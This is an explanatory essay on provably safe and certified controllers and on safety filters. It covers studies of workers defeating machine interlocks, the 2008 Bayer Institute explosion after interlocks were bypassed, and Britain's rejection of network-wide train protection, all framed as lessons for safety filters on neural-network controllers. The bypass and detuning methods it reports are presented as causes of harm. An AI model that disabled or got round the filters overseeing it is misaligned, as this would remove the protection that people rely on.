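# Why provably safe controllers are often abandoned in deployment and what that implies for AI

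## What counts as a provably safe controller, and why it costs performance

A controller is the device or software that determines what a machine does next based on its sensor readings. Examples include the relay that cuts power to a saw and the program that steers a driverless car. A provably safe controller comes with a mathematical proof that the machine will stay out of certain harmful states as long as stated conditions hold. Industry separately certifies safety devices against published standards. Both kinds of controller tend to slow machines down or stop them more often than operators would like, and operators and firms have sometimes switched them off, loosened their settings or removed them. How often this happens, and what distinguishes the controllers people abandon from those they keep, are open questions. They matter for artificial intelligence because engineers now propose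 the same methods for machines run by neural networks, whose behaviour is often too complex to prove safe directly.

A cart rolling towards a wall is enough to show what such an argument contains. The specification, a written statement of what must never happen, is that the cart must not hit the wall. The assumption is that the brakes can always take at least b metres per second off the cart's speed every second. The proof is school physics. A cart that brakes at rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds, and it averages half its starting speed on the way, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. The cart is therefore safe if

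distance ≥ v²/(2b)

and any controller that keeps this inequality true meets the specification.

Suppose the floor usually allows braking of 6 m/s², but the engineers assume 3 m/s² because it is sometimes wet. One metre from the wall, their controller permits 2.45 m/s, while the usual floor would allow 3.46 m/s. On most days, then, the cart runs about 29% slower than it needs to, and when it brakes hard it stops with half a metre to spare. The lower limit prevents a crash on a wet patch, where a cart doing 3.46 m/s at the same distance would hit the wall at 2.45 m/s.

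A safety proof applies to the mathematical model of the cart, which differs from the physical cart. Gurriet's thesis, *Applied Safety Critical Control* (2020), examines how a system and its model must relate for a guarantee about one to carry over to the other. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) responds to a common complaint that safety guarantees promise the impossible. It explains that a guarantee sets out the conditions under which a particular system will avoid a particular class of failure, and doesn't cover other conditions or failures. The specification can also differ from what people need. For example, a cart proven never to touch the wall can still run over someone's foot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) separates verification (did we build the system right?) from validation (did we build the right system?).

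### Three grades of assurance

The formally verified controller is at the top, because someone has proved that it meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Even then, the proof may cover only part of the machine. A programmer can mistype a stopping rule that has been proved correct, and a proof that covers the program as well still doesn't rule out a loose sensor cable.

A certified controller is one that an assessor has accepted as meeting a safety standard, usually based on analysis and tests. The parent standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The machine has an interlock, a device that prevents it from running unless a safety condition holds. When a worker lifts the cover, the interlock cuts the motor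 and applies a brake. The required safety function is to stop the blade within one second if the cover rises 5 mm or more. The requirement also sets how reliably this must happen, using a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 (lowest) to 4, and the blade in this example is assigned SIL 2.

Machine builders more often use a related standard, ISO 13849, which grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. The level a machine needs depends on whether the likely injury is reversible, how often and how long people are in the danger zone, and whether they could get out of the way. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) sets the two scales side by side, as bands of dangerous failures per hour. The third column below converts those bands into years of non-stop running.

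| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

SIL 4 does not occur in machinery. Where it does apply, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for a system in continuous use is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Nobody can observe a machine for that long, so the rate has to be calculated. Hauke and colleagues explain that under ISO 13849, designers calculate it from component failure data, the redundancy in the circuit and the quality of its self-tests, and follow prescribed procedures to guard against software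 and design errors.

These figures count dangerous failures, in which the safety function does not work, but not needless stops. An interlock that halts the line ten times a shift for no reason can therefore have the same rating as one that never halts it needlessly, and a buyer cannot tell them apart from the certificate alone.

The lowest grade is caution without proof or certificate, and it is common. Gurriet writes that very little of the theory reaches practice, where safety margins are "typically empiric and/or heuristic". For the cart, this might be a flat limit of 1.5 m/s anywhere within two metres of the wall, chosen because it looked comfortable in trials. On the wet floor, that limit is far too strict at two metres, where 3.46 m/s would be safe, and too loose in the last 38 centimetres, where a cart moving at 1.5 m/s can no longer stop before the wall. A controller can therefore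 be both slow and unsafe, so cautious behaviour is poor evidence of how well anyone has assured a machine's safety.

The grades overlap in practice. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) notes that IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, particularly at the higher SILs. A certified product may therefore have a formally verified core.

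### How a safety filter works

Proving a complicated controller safe is hard, and engineers would have to repeat the work after every update. They usually avoid this by adding a safety filter, a separate component that checks the main controller's commands and changes those that could lead to harm. The proof then has to cover only the filter. The main controller can be a neural network or a person, and engineers can change it without repeating the proof.

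The first step in building a filter is to define a safe set of states, which excludes any state where failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. For the cart, a state is a distance and a speed, and the safe set contains every pair that satisfies the stopping inequality.

The controller also needs a fallback action that keeps the machine inside the set from any point in it. The cart's fallback is full braking. If the inequality holds when braking starts, it keeps holding until the cart stops.

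The last piece is the override rule, which the filter applies at every control cycle, many times a second. The filter calculates whether the cart could still stop in time if it followed the main controller's command for one cycle and then braked fully. If it could, the filter passes the command unchanged; otherwise, the filter brakes. This works indefinitely because the cart starts in a state from which braking works, and the filter passes only commands after which braking will still work. By the time the filter has to refuse a command, the previous cycle's check has already shown that the fallback is good. Hsu and colleagues note that a filter might never use its fallback, as long as it keeps the fallback available.

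A filter that switches between "no change" and "full brakes" has an awkward habit at the edge of the safe set. If the main controller keeps pushing towards the wall, the brakes snap on and off, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Control barrier functions are the standard remedy. The designer defines a safety margin h(x) for each state x, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the cart, h is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The filter then permits only actions u for which

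dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under that action, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. In words, the margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it must shrink, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. The function h counts as a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that meets the condition. Among the actions that do, the filter picks the one closest to what the main controller asked for.

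Hess and colleagues ran both designs on a simulated cart with maximum braking of 5 m/s², starting 8 metres from the wall at 6 m/s under a main controller that never brakes. The switching filter does nothing until the cart is 3.6 metres from the wall, then brakes at the limit. The barrier version, with α(h) = 2h, starts braking at about 6.6 metres by their formula, and brakes more gently. Both carts stop in time, but the gentler braking requires the barrier version to slow down sooner.

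### Where the lost speed comes from

Engineers call a controller conservative if it forbids or interrupts many actions that would have been safe, and permissive if it intervenes only when intervention is close to necessary. The filter on the cart is conservative because its designers assumed the worst floor, and designers usually have to make other allowances too. Suppose the distance sensor can overestimate by up to 0.2 metres, the brakes take a tenth of a second to engage, and the only verified fallback is a gentle stop at 1 m/s². Each row below adds one allowance to those above it.

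| What the filter allows for | Permitted speed 1 m from the wall |
|---|---|
| Usual floor (6 m/s²), perfect sensing | 3.46 m/s |
| Worst floor (3 m/s²) | 2.45 m/s |
| Sensor error of 0.2 m | 2.19 m/s |
| Brake delay of 0.1 s | 1.91 m/s |
| Fallback of only 1 m/s² | 1.17 m/s |

Each allowance is reasonable on its own, but together they cut the speed by two-thirds. The wet floor, the bad reading and the slow brake will rarely coincide, but a worst-case proof has to cover the case where they do. Designers can instead prove only that the chance of failure stays below some figure. Hsu and colleagues think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, where the events that kill people are often the ones a probabilistic guarantee leaves out as too rare.

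The weak fallback in the last row is unrelated to the floor or the sensors. A filter must step in while its fallback can still succeed, so a weak fallback makes it intervene early and often, even when the main controller could have handled the situation easily. A short planning horizon has a similar effect. One of the filters that Hess and colleagues tested plans ahead and accepts a command only if it can find a way to stop within the next 1.5 seconds. With braking at 5 m/s², this limits the cart to 7.5 m/s, even if the wall is a kilometre away.

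In principle every machine has a largest possible safe set, and a filter that used it would intervene only when it had to. The cart's can be written on one line. For most machines nobody can compute it, because the computation required by the general method grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe the machine's state. Hsu and colleagues put the method's practical limit at about six variables. Designers therefore use smaller sets that they can handle, often built by hand, and performance suffers because the machine can't use the safe states these sets leave out. Some safe set is nearly always easy to find, but it may not allow the machine to do anything useful. For example, a robot that never moves will not drive into anything. People disagree about how far better engineering can reduce these losses.

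Guaranteeing safety restricts a controller more around people than around fixed obstacles such as walls, because people can move unpredictably. A safety filter that allows for anything a pedestrian might do may find no permitted way forward, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype driverless cars that failed to find a provably safe gap on a moderately busy motorway and took the exit ramp instead.

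People who work with such a machine see nuisance interventions (stops, alarms or braking when there was no real danger), not the safe set. On the usual floor, the filter makes a nuisance intervention whenever it brakes a cart moving at between 2.45 and 3.46 m/s at one metre. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by how often a filter acts, how much it changes the command, whether it acts far from any real limit, and how large a safe set it leaves. They also observe that tolerance varies with the setting. Lift doors that reopen for nobody are a small annoyance because people can take the stairs, but a pilot interviewed during the development of one aircraft system expected that a single false manoeuvre would make pilots turn it off.

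### Bypass, detune, replace

People who find a safety controller in their way may switch it off, or they may bypass it, which means making it ineffective while leaving it installed. On the cart, someone could fix a strip of card in front of the distance sensor or wire a jumper across the brake relay, and the filter would still be bolted to the frame with its certificate on file. The standards offer limited help with this. According to the IEC's guide, IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised people who damage or otherwise impair a safety function.

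Detuning a controller here means changing its settings so that its safety limits bind less often. (Process engineers usually use the word to mean lowering a controller's gain.) For example, someone opens the cart's configuration file and changes the assumed braking from 3 to 6. The filter still runs and the theorem is still valid, but its guarantee now depends on an assumption that is false whenever the floor is wet. Detuning is sometimes justified. If a month of measurements shows that the floor never gives less than 4, then changing the setting from 3 to 4 lets the cart go 15% faster without becoming less safe. Some designers let users either turn off or detune the system. The F-16 fighter's ground-collision system, for example, has an off switch and a setting with smaller buffers.

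Replacing a controller means removing it in favour of one with weaker assurance. For example, the cart's owner might take out the proved filter and fit a camera system that did well in trials. This counts as replacement even if the cart then has fewer accidents, because the argument that it is safe is now weaker. The accident record has to be checked separately.

All three differ from never adopting a controller. A firm that evaluates the filter and then buys the faster cart instead has not abandoned anything. Its decision is evidence about the price of assurance, or about how the firm expected the filter to affect its output, but not about how people behave after they have used one. Pilot schemes are borderline cases. If a company fits filters to ten carts and then declines to buy them for the other thousand, most of its carts never had a filter, and the ten that do may keep running as designed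 for years.

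## Factory machines: safety interlocks defeated by the people they protect

The cutting area of a modern lathe or milling machine sits behind a door, and the machine runs only while that door is shut. In a common design, a metal tongue on the door slides into a switch on the frame, which lets the control system start the motor. Opening the door pulls the tongue out and stops the machine. If the moving parts take a while to stop, a lock can hold the door shut until they do.

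A door interlock is about the simplest safety filter there is. It passes every command while the door is closed and blocks dangerous movement while it is open. It is also very conservative, because it stops the machine for a setter who wants to creep the tool towards a workpiece with the door open, just as it does for someone reaching towards a spindle at full speed.

Such an interlock is certified rather than proven safe. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 14119, sets out the design rules. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, the British version, refers designers to other standards, including ISO 13849, for the path from the switch's signal to the stopped machine. European law lets manufacturers of most machines assess conformity themselves and declare it with a CE mark, so often no outsider has checked the work.

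An ISO 13849 performance level covers faults in the interlock itself, but not a worker who buys a second tongue as a spare part and leaves it in the slot. Every component then works as rated, and the machine runs with its door open. Specialists call this defeating a safeguard, a term that covers any bypass as well as removing the guard altogether. *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015), published by German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of the country's statutory accident insurers, includes a photograph of the spare-tongue trick.

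### Two German studies

The insurers kept finding defeated safeguards when they investigated accidents, but did not reliably know how common they were. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) therefore surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. According to the complete German report, available from DGUV, a full count was impractical because the metalworking insurers' area alone had about 133,000 firms, and the team expected that inspecting them all would paralyse the inspectorates for years.

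The team asked for estimates instead, mostly from people on courses at the insurers' training centres. About 65% of the 940 who answered were inspectors or safety engineers. On average, respondents thought that just under 37% of safeguards were defeated, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*). Safety engineers who worked in the firms estimated just under a third.

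The 202 machine examinations show how and why people defeat safeguards but not how often, because inspectors filled in a form only when they came across a defeated safeguard or a worker pointed one out. Most of the machines were fairly modern, with 58% dating from 1995 or later, and about half carried a CE mark. Defeating the safeguard took 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool for it. The standard then in force already required interlocks to resist defeat by hand or with everyday objects such as screws, coins and keys.

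On about 30 to 40% of the machines where someone had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or for setup, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. On the others, a safe method apparently existed, but people defeated the safeguard anyway. Many told the inspectors that this let them work faster or see the process better. When people had defeated a safeguard for one particular task, they left it defeated during normal production in 69% of cases.

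The operators also rated the danger of defeating interlocks lower than the inspectors did, at an average of 2.5 against 4.2 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). The machines had a record of 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though the team cautioned that defeated interlocks could not be blamed for all of them.

The more recent evidence is DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Most were safety professionals, and all respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey at trade fairs and seminars, in journals or on social media. One invitation appeared in a Mining Report article called *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, a title that probably attracted mainly readers who already thought the subject important.

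| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940, mainly through training centres | 839, self-selected |
| Industries | Metalworking | All, including some public bodies |
| What they estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

Permanently defeating an interlock is more dangerous than defeating it temporarily, because it also exposes people who do not know the interlock has been defeated. When asked which tasks most often lead to temporary defeat, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1% setup and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. In all three, someone usually needs to watch the machine move, or move it precisely, with the guard out of the way.

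Reported defeat also varied with the type of safeguard. Among the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as interlocked doors. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats. DGUV attributes the lowest figure to these last devices getting in the way less. That is plausible, because a light barrier stops the machine when someone reaches in but does not block the view or have to be opened. But the question did not adjust for how many of each device a plant has, and a plant with few light barriers will have few defeated ones.

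Managers often know that safeguards are being defeated. Of the respondents, 50.7% knew of a case in which a superior was aware of it, and only 16.9% could clearly say there had been no such case. In addition, 21.3% had seen the manufacturers' own staff defeat safeguards during commissioning or servicing. Some respondents added that fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with a substitute tongue.

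### How far to trust the estimates

The 37% and 27.2% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of safeguards and the second a share of machines. A DGUV press release on the first study blurred this difference by giving 37% as a share of machines. The industries surveyed also differ. The closest match to the 2006 sample is the later survey's respondents from wood and metal firms, who put the share of machines at 39.6%. If each of their machines had three safeguards, the share of safeguards defeated would be between about 13% (one defeated on each affected machine) and 39.6% (all three defeated). The old figure of 37% is within that range, so the surveys are compatible with either a large fall in defeating or none.

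Asked to compare the present with ten years earlier, 57.3% of respondents believed that fewer machines were affected, 18.5% believed that more were, and 24.2% saw no change. The majority view has some basis, since most respondents had more than ten years' experience and the law had meanwhile put more pressure on manufacturers and operators. But the survey is weak evidence of a decline, because the answers are recollections, largely from people whose job is to reduce defeating, and DGUV introduces the same survey by noting that safety experts across all industries report that the problem persists.

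The surveys could overestimate or underestimate how often interlocks are defeated. People who worry about the practice were probably more likely to answer, which would push the estimates up. Workers can also hide it, which would push them down. In the 2006 cases, they could quickly undo about 90% of the bypasses, for example before an inspection. The averages also give a respondent who knows five machines the same weight as one who knows five thousand. Still, the surveys support the conclusion that the practice is concentrated in certain tasks and is common, since hundreds of specialists would have to be very wrong for it to be rare.

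The survey's most quoted comparison also needs careful reading. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines where superiors tolerated it and 22.9% where they did not. For permanent defeat, the figures were 10.9% and 5.7%. DGUV takes this as a sign that managers have a huge influence. It may well be right, but the group whose superiors did not tolerate the practice contains only about 140 people, and each respondent reported both the tolerance and the share of machines. Managers also have more chances to notice a defeated safeguard in a plant where there are many, so part of the link would appear even if managers had no influence. The 22.9% figure is still high for firms that reportedly do not tolerate the practice.

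### Taking away the reason

ISO 14119 treats defeating as something a designer can predict. The insurers' research institute developed an assessment matrix that the standard has adopted, and DGUV now also offers it as a web application, *MaSeM*. The user lists the tasks people must do on the machine, including setup, cleaning and fault clearance, and the operating modes in which they do them. The user then asks whether the mode permits the task and whether someone can do it without defeating a safeguard. If either answer is no, DGUV counts the machine as unsafe, however small the other benefits of defeating might be. Otherwise the user considers what a worker would gain by defeating the safeguard. Manufacturing Automation, a trade magazine, lists 11 common incentives, the first of which is making the job easier or more convenient.

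A trial of a related tool shows why the assessment goes task by task. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, safety practitioners at four companies rated how likely workers were to bypass each safeguard. For one company's conveyor, which was inside an interlocked enclosure, the practitioners rated the likelihood of bypass as high when workers had to clear a jam but only moderate for weekly cleaning. They found no incentive to bypass the safeguards on another company's machine, which workers monitored from outside the enclosure. On a wrapping machine with light curtains, they rated the likelihood as high for ordinary wrapping work.

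Once the designer has found such a task, the preferred remedy is to provide a safe way to do it. For setup, DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) recommends a special mode in which trained staff can move the machine safely from inside the hazardous area, if necessary with a hand-held control. The machine might move at a quarter of its normal speed, and only while the worker holds down a button. This makes the controller more permissive but keeps the safety argument, because the worker is now protected by slow movement under their own control instead of by the closed door. The guide turns only after that to making defeat harder, for instance with one-way screws that keep the tongue on the door, and to control systems that detect it. For example, if a door switch never changes state between production cycles, someone has probably inserted a spare tongue.

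Nobody seems to have measured how much adding new operating modes reduces the bypassing of interlocks. The 2006 cases suggest that new modes would remove the need for a bypass in a large minority of them. In the others, a safe mode would have to be nearly as quick and convenient as the bypass, which is harder to design.

### The explosion at Institute, West Virginia

Interlocks also guard chemical processes, where bypassing them can endanger far more people than the person who does it. On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published the official account, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion*, in 2011.

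The vessel, called a residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, so that the plant could burn the waste solvent as boiler fuel. Methomyl releases heat as it decomposes. The safe method was to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, heat it to 135 °C and then feed in the waste slowly, so that the methomyl broke down on arrival instead of building up. An interlock kept the feed valve shut until the contents were hot enough. Other interlocks required acceptable pressure and a working circulation flow.

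The original design specified a minimum of 85 °C, but tests showed that the process needed 135 °C, so engineers added a heater. The heater was too weak, and several operators told investigators that it reached only about 130 °C. Some of them therefore bypassed the temperature interlock at start-up and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was still 5 to 10 degrees short. The reaction supplied the remaining heat, and nothing bad happened. To the operators, the interlock was intervening needlessly at every start-up.

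But the bypass let the valve open at any temperature, even on a cold and empty vessel, and not just when the vessel was a few degrees short of the threshold. A stronger heater would have solved the problem. A slightly lower threshold might have too, if chemists had first shown it to be safe, and the interlock would still have kept waste out of a cold vessel.

In August 2008 the unit was restarting after a long shutdown, with a new vessel and a new control system that the operators had barely trained on. Stocks of methomyl were running low. A missing valve and a broken one upset the solvent mixture upstream, so methomyl that should have crystallised stayed dissolved, and the waste contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22%. Staff saw no crystals and concluded that the unit had not made any methomyl yet. Laboratory results showed that it had, but nobody acted on them.

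At about 4 a.m. on the 28th, an operator opened the feed valve by hand. The vessel was nearly empty, and nobody had added the solvent or heated it. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock as usual, and programmers had left the flow interlock bypassed too. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed was running. When a worker started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m., the contents were at 60 to 65 °C. The temperature then began to climb because the methomyl and a related chemical were giving off heat. The operator took the rise as a sign that the heater was working, but its steam valve was shut.

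A pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to look. At 10:33 the vessel burst. One of the two died at the scene and the other died 41 days later. Eight people needed treatment for possible chemical exposure, and officials told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The 5,700-pound vessel tore through the production unit. A tank for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, stood about 70 feet away in another direction. The tank survived, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a direct hit near the top of its shield might have released the chemical.

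The interlocks were the most important protection against this accident, but little ensured that they would work. They ran inside the ordinary control system, with no independent safety system as a backup. Changing them required a password, but a supervisor's log-on had been left open during the start-up. A 2005 hazard review found that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but it did not recommend better access control. Its risk ratings also assumed that the interlocks would be active. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had already called for a review of the procedure for bypassing interlocks.

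How much managers knew is less clear. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* (2009) states that managers had long known about the undersized heater and that the bypassing was longstanding. In its final report, the board concluded that management was too remote from the work to know that operators were bypassing interlocks. Both accounts could be true of senior managers, but investigators also found that supervisors commonly left their passwords logged in so that operators could get past troublesome safety systems.

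Bayer did not rebuild the unit, and in January 2011 it announced that it would stop making and using methyl isocyanate at the site. The Board's first recommendation to the company was to stop assuming in its hazard analyses that safeguards would be working, and to examine, for each accident scenario, the risk that someone would deliberately bypass them.

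## British railways: automatic train protection piloted, then rejected for the whole network

Bayer's operators bypassed interlocks that were already installed, but on Britain's railways the main decision came before network-wide installation. In 1995, after trials on two lines, the government declined to install automatic train protection (ATP) across the whole network. Two years later, a train fitted with working ATP crashed with the system switched off.

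Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a fast train needs a long distance to stop. A driver who first reacts at a red signal is usually too late, so the signals before it show a caution. Drivers very rarely miss both the caution and the red signal, but a large railway has so many red signals that it happens fairly regularly. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, counted 167 fatal collisions and derailments with a known cause in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010. The most common cause, in 61 of them, was a train passing a signal at danger.

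### Three ways to catch a missed signal

Britain's older safety system is the Automatic Warning System (AWS). A bell rings in the cab as the train approaches a green signal, and a horn sounds for any other. If the driver does not press a button within a few seconds of the horn, the brakes come on. But a driver who presses it out of habit prevents the braking and can carry on at full speed towards a red signal.

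ATP works even if the driver is not paying attention. Equipment on the track sends the train's computer the distance to the next stopping point and the speed limits on the way. The computer works out the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time, and brakes if the train exceeds it. This calculation uses the same stopping inequality as the cart in the first section. Engineers call the plot of permitted speed against distance a braking curve, and it falls to zero at the stopping point.

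The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) is a cheaper compromise that checks the train only at certain points. Transmitters ahead of a red signal trigger the brakes if a train passes over them too fast, and others at the signal stop any train that runs past it. A fast train may still travel some way beyond the signal before stopping. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) reports that Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks at privatisation, estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65% of accidents caused by passing red signals, for about 20% of the cost of ATP. A minister later gave Parliament an industry estimate that TPWS would remove over 80% of the risk that ATP would remove, though this figure measures risk rather than accidents (Hansard, 2002).

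The strength of the assurance behind the British pilot equipment is harder to establish. Crossrail's *Great Western ATP Report* says that British Rail, the state operator, chose the Great Western version in the late 1980s for one of two extensive trials. Evans writes that both pilots had proved technically viable by 1994. The published evaluations report neither a formal proof nor a safety integrity level for either pilot, and the first parts of IEC 61508 appeared only in 1998. The pilots therefore count as equipment that engineers have analysed and tested, a grade below Paris Metro line 14, whose builders proved its safety software correct.

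### From Clapham to the 1995 decision

The push for ATP came from an accident that it could not have prevented. In December 1988 a wiring mistake left a signal near Clapham Junction in London showing green when it should have been red, and the collision that followed killed 35 people. During Sir Anthony Hidden's public inquiry, another crash killed five people and a third killed two. Driver errors caused both of these later crashes, and ATP would have prevented them, so Hidden considered it too. He recommended that British Rail fit ATP to a large part of the network within five years, starting with the busiest lines.

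Hidden put the cost of automatic train protection (ATP) at £140 million, according to the risk journalist Mike Hanley, and asked British Rail to work out the costs and benefits. British Rail tested ATP on the Great Western and Chiltern lines out of London. By 1994 it expected that fitting ATP across the whole network would cost £750 million and save about 50 lives. Hanley reports this as about £14 million per life, but the division gives £15 million, so at least one of the figures is presumably rounded.

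Evans reaches the same conclusion by a different calculation. He puts the cost at £482 million, the damage and disruption avoided at £32 million, and the deaths and injuries avoided at £25 million. He valued each death prevented at £784,000, so £25 million corresponds to about 32 deaths, counting injuries as fractions of a death. Subtracting the avoided damage and disruption from the cost leaves £450 million, or £14.1 million for each of those deaths. His totals are probably smaller than British Rail's because he discounted future sums at 8% a year. The safety regulator, the HSE, thought ATP might save up to 25% more lives than British Rail had assumed, which reduced the cost per death prevented to £11 million. Either figure is many times the roughly £700,000 that the government then used to value a life on the roads, and several times the roughly £2 million that Hanley gives for the railways.

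Riddington and colleagues link the postponement of ATP to the government's 1993 decision to privatise British Rail. British Rail's board told the railway inspectorate that tight finances and uncertainty about the future had affected the timetable for ATP.

On 30 March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, announced the decision in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard (1995)). Accidents that ATP could prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. British Rail and Railtrack had advised him that the costs of fitting the whole network "far outweigh the benefits". The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the HSE, agreed and thought that other safety investments would probably save more lives for the money. Mawhinney did not rule out ATP on parts of the network, on new high-speed lines or in large resignalling schemes, and both pilots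 would continue.

By the definitions in the first section, Britain did not abandon ATP on most of its network, because it had never installed it there. Some other countries installed it much more widely. Evans reports that in 2009 ATP covered 4.2% of track in the United Kingdom, 47.2% in France, 90% in Germany and 99% in the Netherlands.

### Did the money save more lives elsewhere?

The case against ATP was that it cost too much for what it achieved, and that the same money would save more lives if spent elsewhere.

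The evidence that ATP was poor value is strong. In *The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain*, Evans (1996) accepted that ATP "would certainly save lives" but found that its costs far outweighed its benefits. In his later figures, the benefits were 12% of the costs, rising only to about 20% if each life is valued at £2 million. Evans notes that the 8% discount rate was high, which made ATP look worse, but that the 1994 cost estimate now looks too low, which made ATP look better.

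British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, they may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so they may have to adopt one whose costs exceed its benefits. Evans argues that this test made sense when the only price on a death was compensation. The miner's widow in the 1949 case received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 money, while the official value of preventing a death in 2009 was £1.59 million. Even under this test, ATP's cost was fairly clearly disproportionate, since on Evans's figures it was 18 times the value of the lives saved.

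The claim about saving lives elsewhere is weaker. Hanley reports that local authorities had only about £100,000 to spend for each life saved on the roads, so £14 million could in principle have saved about 140 people there, but Mawhinney's answer moved no money to the roads. The alternatives it described were mostly aimed at the same railway accidents, and they came slowly. A reminder device for drivers stopped at red signals could bring up to a quarter of ATP's benefits, but in March 1997 another minister told Parliament that it would not be fully installed until 1998 (Hansard (1997)). TPWS was still awaiting its pilot. Evans told Hanley that the railways had let the best become the enemy of the good, because they developed no alternative while studying ATP.

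TPWS, which the railways did install across the network, was also expensive. The table uses Evans's estimates for both British systems and the US regulator's estimate for Positive Train Control (PTC), the American form of ATP. The last column shows the cost per death prevented, after subtracting the damage avoided.

| System | Cost | Deaths and injuries avoided | Damage and disruption avoided | Benefits as share of cost | Net cost per death prevented |
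|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP (1994) | £482m | £25m | £32m | 12% | £14m |
| TPWS (2002) | £550m | £59m | £40m | 18% | £11m |
| PTC, United States | $13,205m | $473m | $201m | 5% | $165m |

The price years and discount rates differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The rows do show that Britain rejected one system as poor value and then bought another that was only slightly better value. Parliament avoided the question of whether TPWS was reasonably practicable by passing regulations that required it. The US Congress did much the same with PTC in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people. In these cases, poor value for money did not reliably stop governments from requiring a safety system once a serious accident had changed the politics.

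### The price of a rare catastrophe

British Rail's cost-benefit study of ATP excluded catastrophic accidents. In its 1994 report, which Riddington and colleagues quote, the board gave seven as the largest number of deaths in an accident that ATP could have prevented, and added that one could easily imagine ten times as many. It called this "a crucial issue" but saw no ready way to quantify it.

On 5 October 1999 a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington station in London, and hit an express head-on. Thirty-one people died. The local train had no ATP, which would have stopped it.

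Riddington and colleagues, who had worked on this question for the public inquiry, tried to account for the missing catastrophes. They ran 1,000 simulations of 25 years of traffic between Paddington and Didcot, the stretch that includes Ladbroke Grove. In their main case, drivers passed about 10.7 red signals a year and 3.8% of these incidents led to an accident, or about one accident every two and a half years. They drew the severity of each simulated accident from a distribution based on 480 cases. In 400 of those cases hardly anyone was hurt, and in one the casualties were equivalent to between 25 and 50 deaths.

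The benefits of ATP exceeded its costs in 48% of the 25-year runs. ATP made a net loss of £0.6 million in the median run but a net gain of £10.8 million on average, because a few runs contained a disaster that it would have prevented. A planner's decision to buy the system would therefore depend on whether they looked at the median or the average.

But most of this improvement came from other assumptions. The main case used a 3% discount rate and valued a life at £2.5 million. With an 8% discount rate, a value of £1 million, a shorter project life, slower traffic growth and fewer missed signals, ATP paid off in only 10% of runs and lost £6.4 million on average, even though the simulation included the same catastrophes. In the severity distribution, accidents equivalent to ten or more deaths account for about 29% of expected casualties. Leaving them out is an error, but correcting it would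 raise the casualty benefit by only about 40%. For the whole network, even ten times the casualty benefit in Evans's table would bring total benefits to 59% of the cost.

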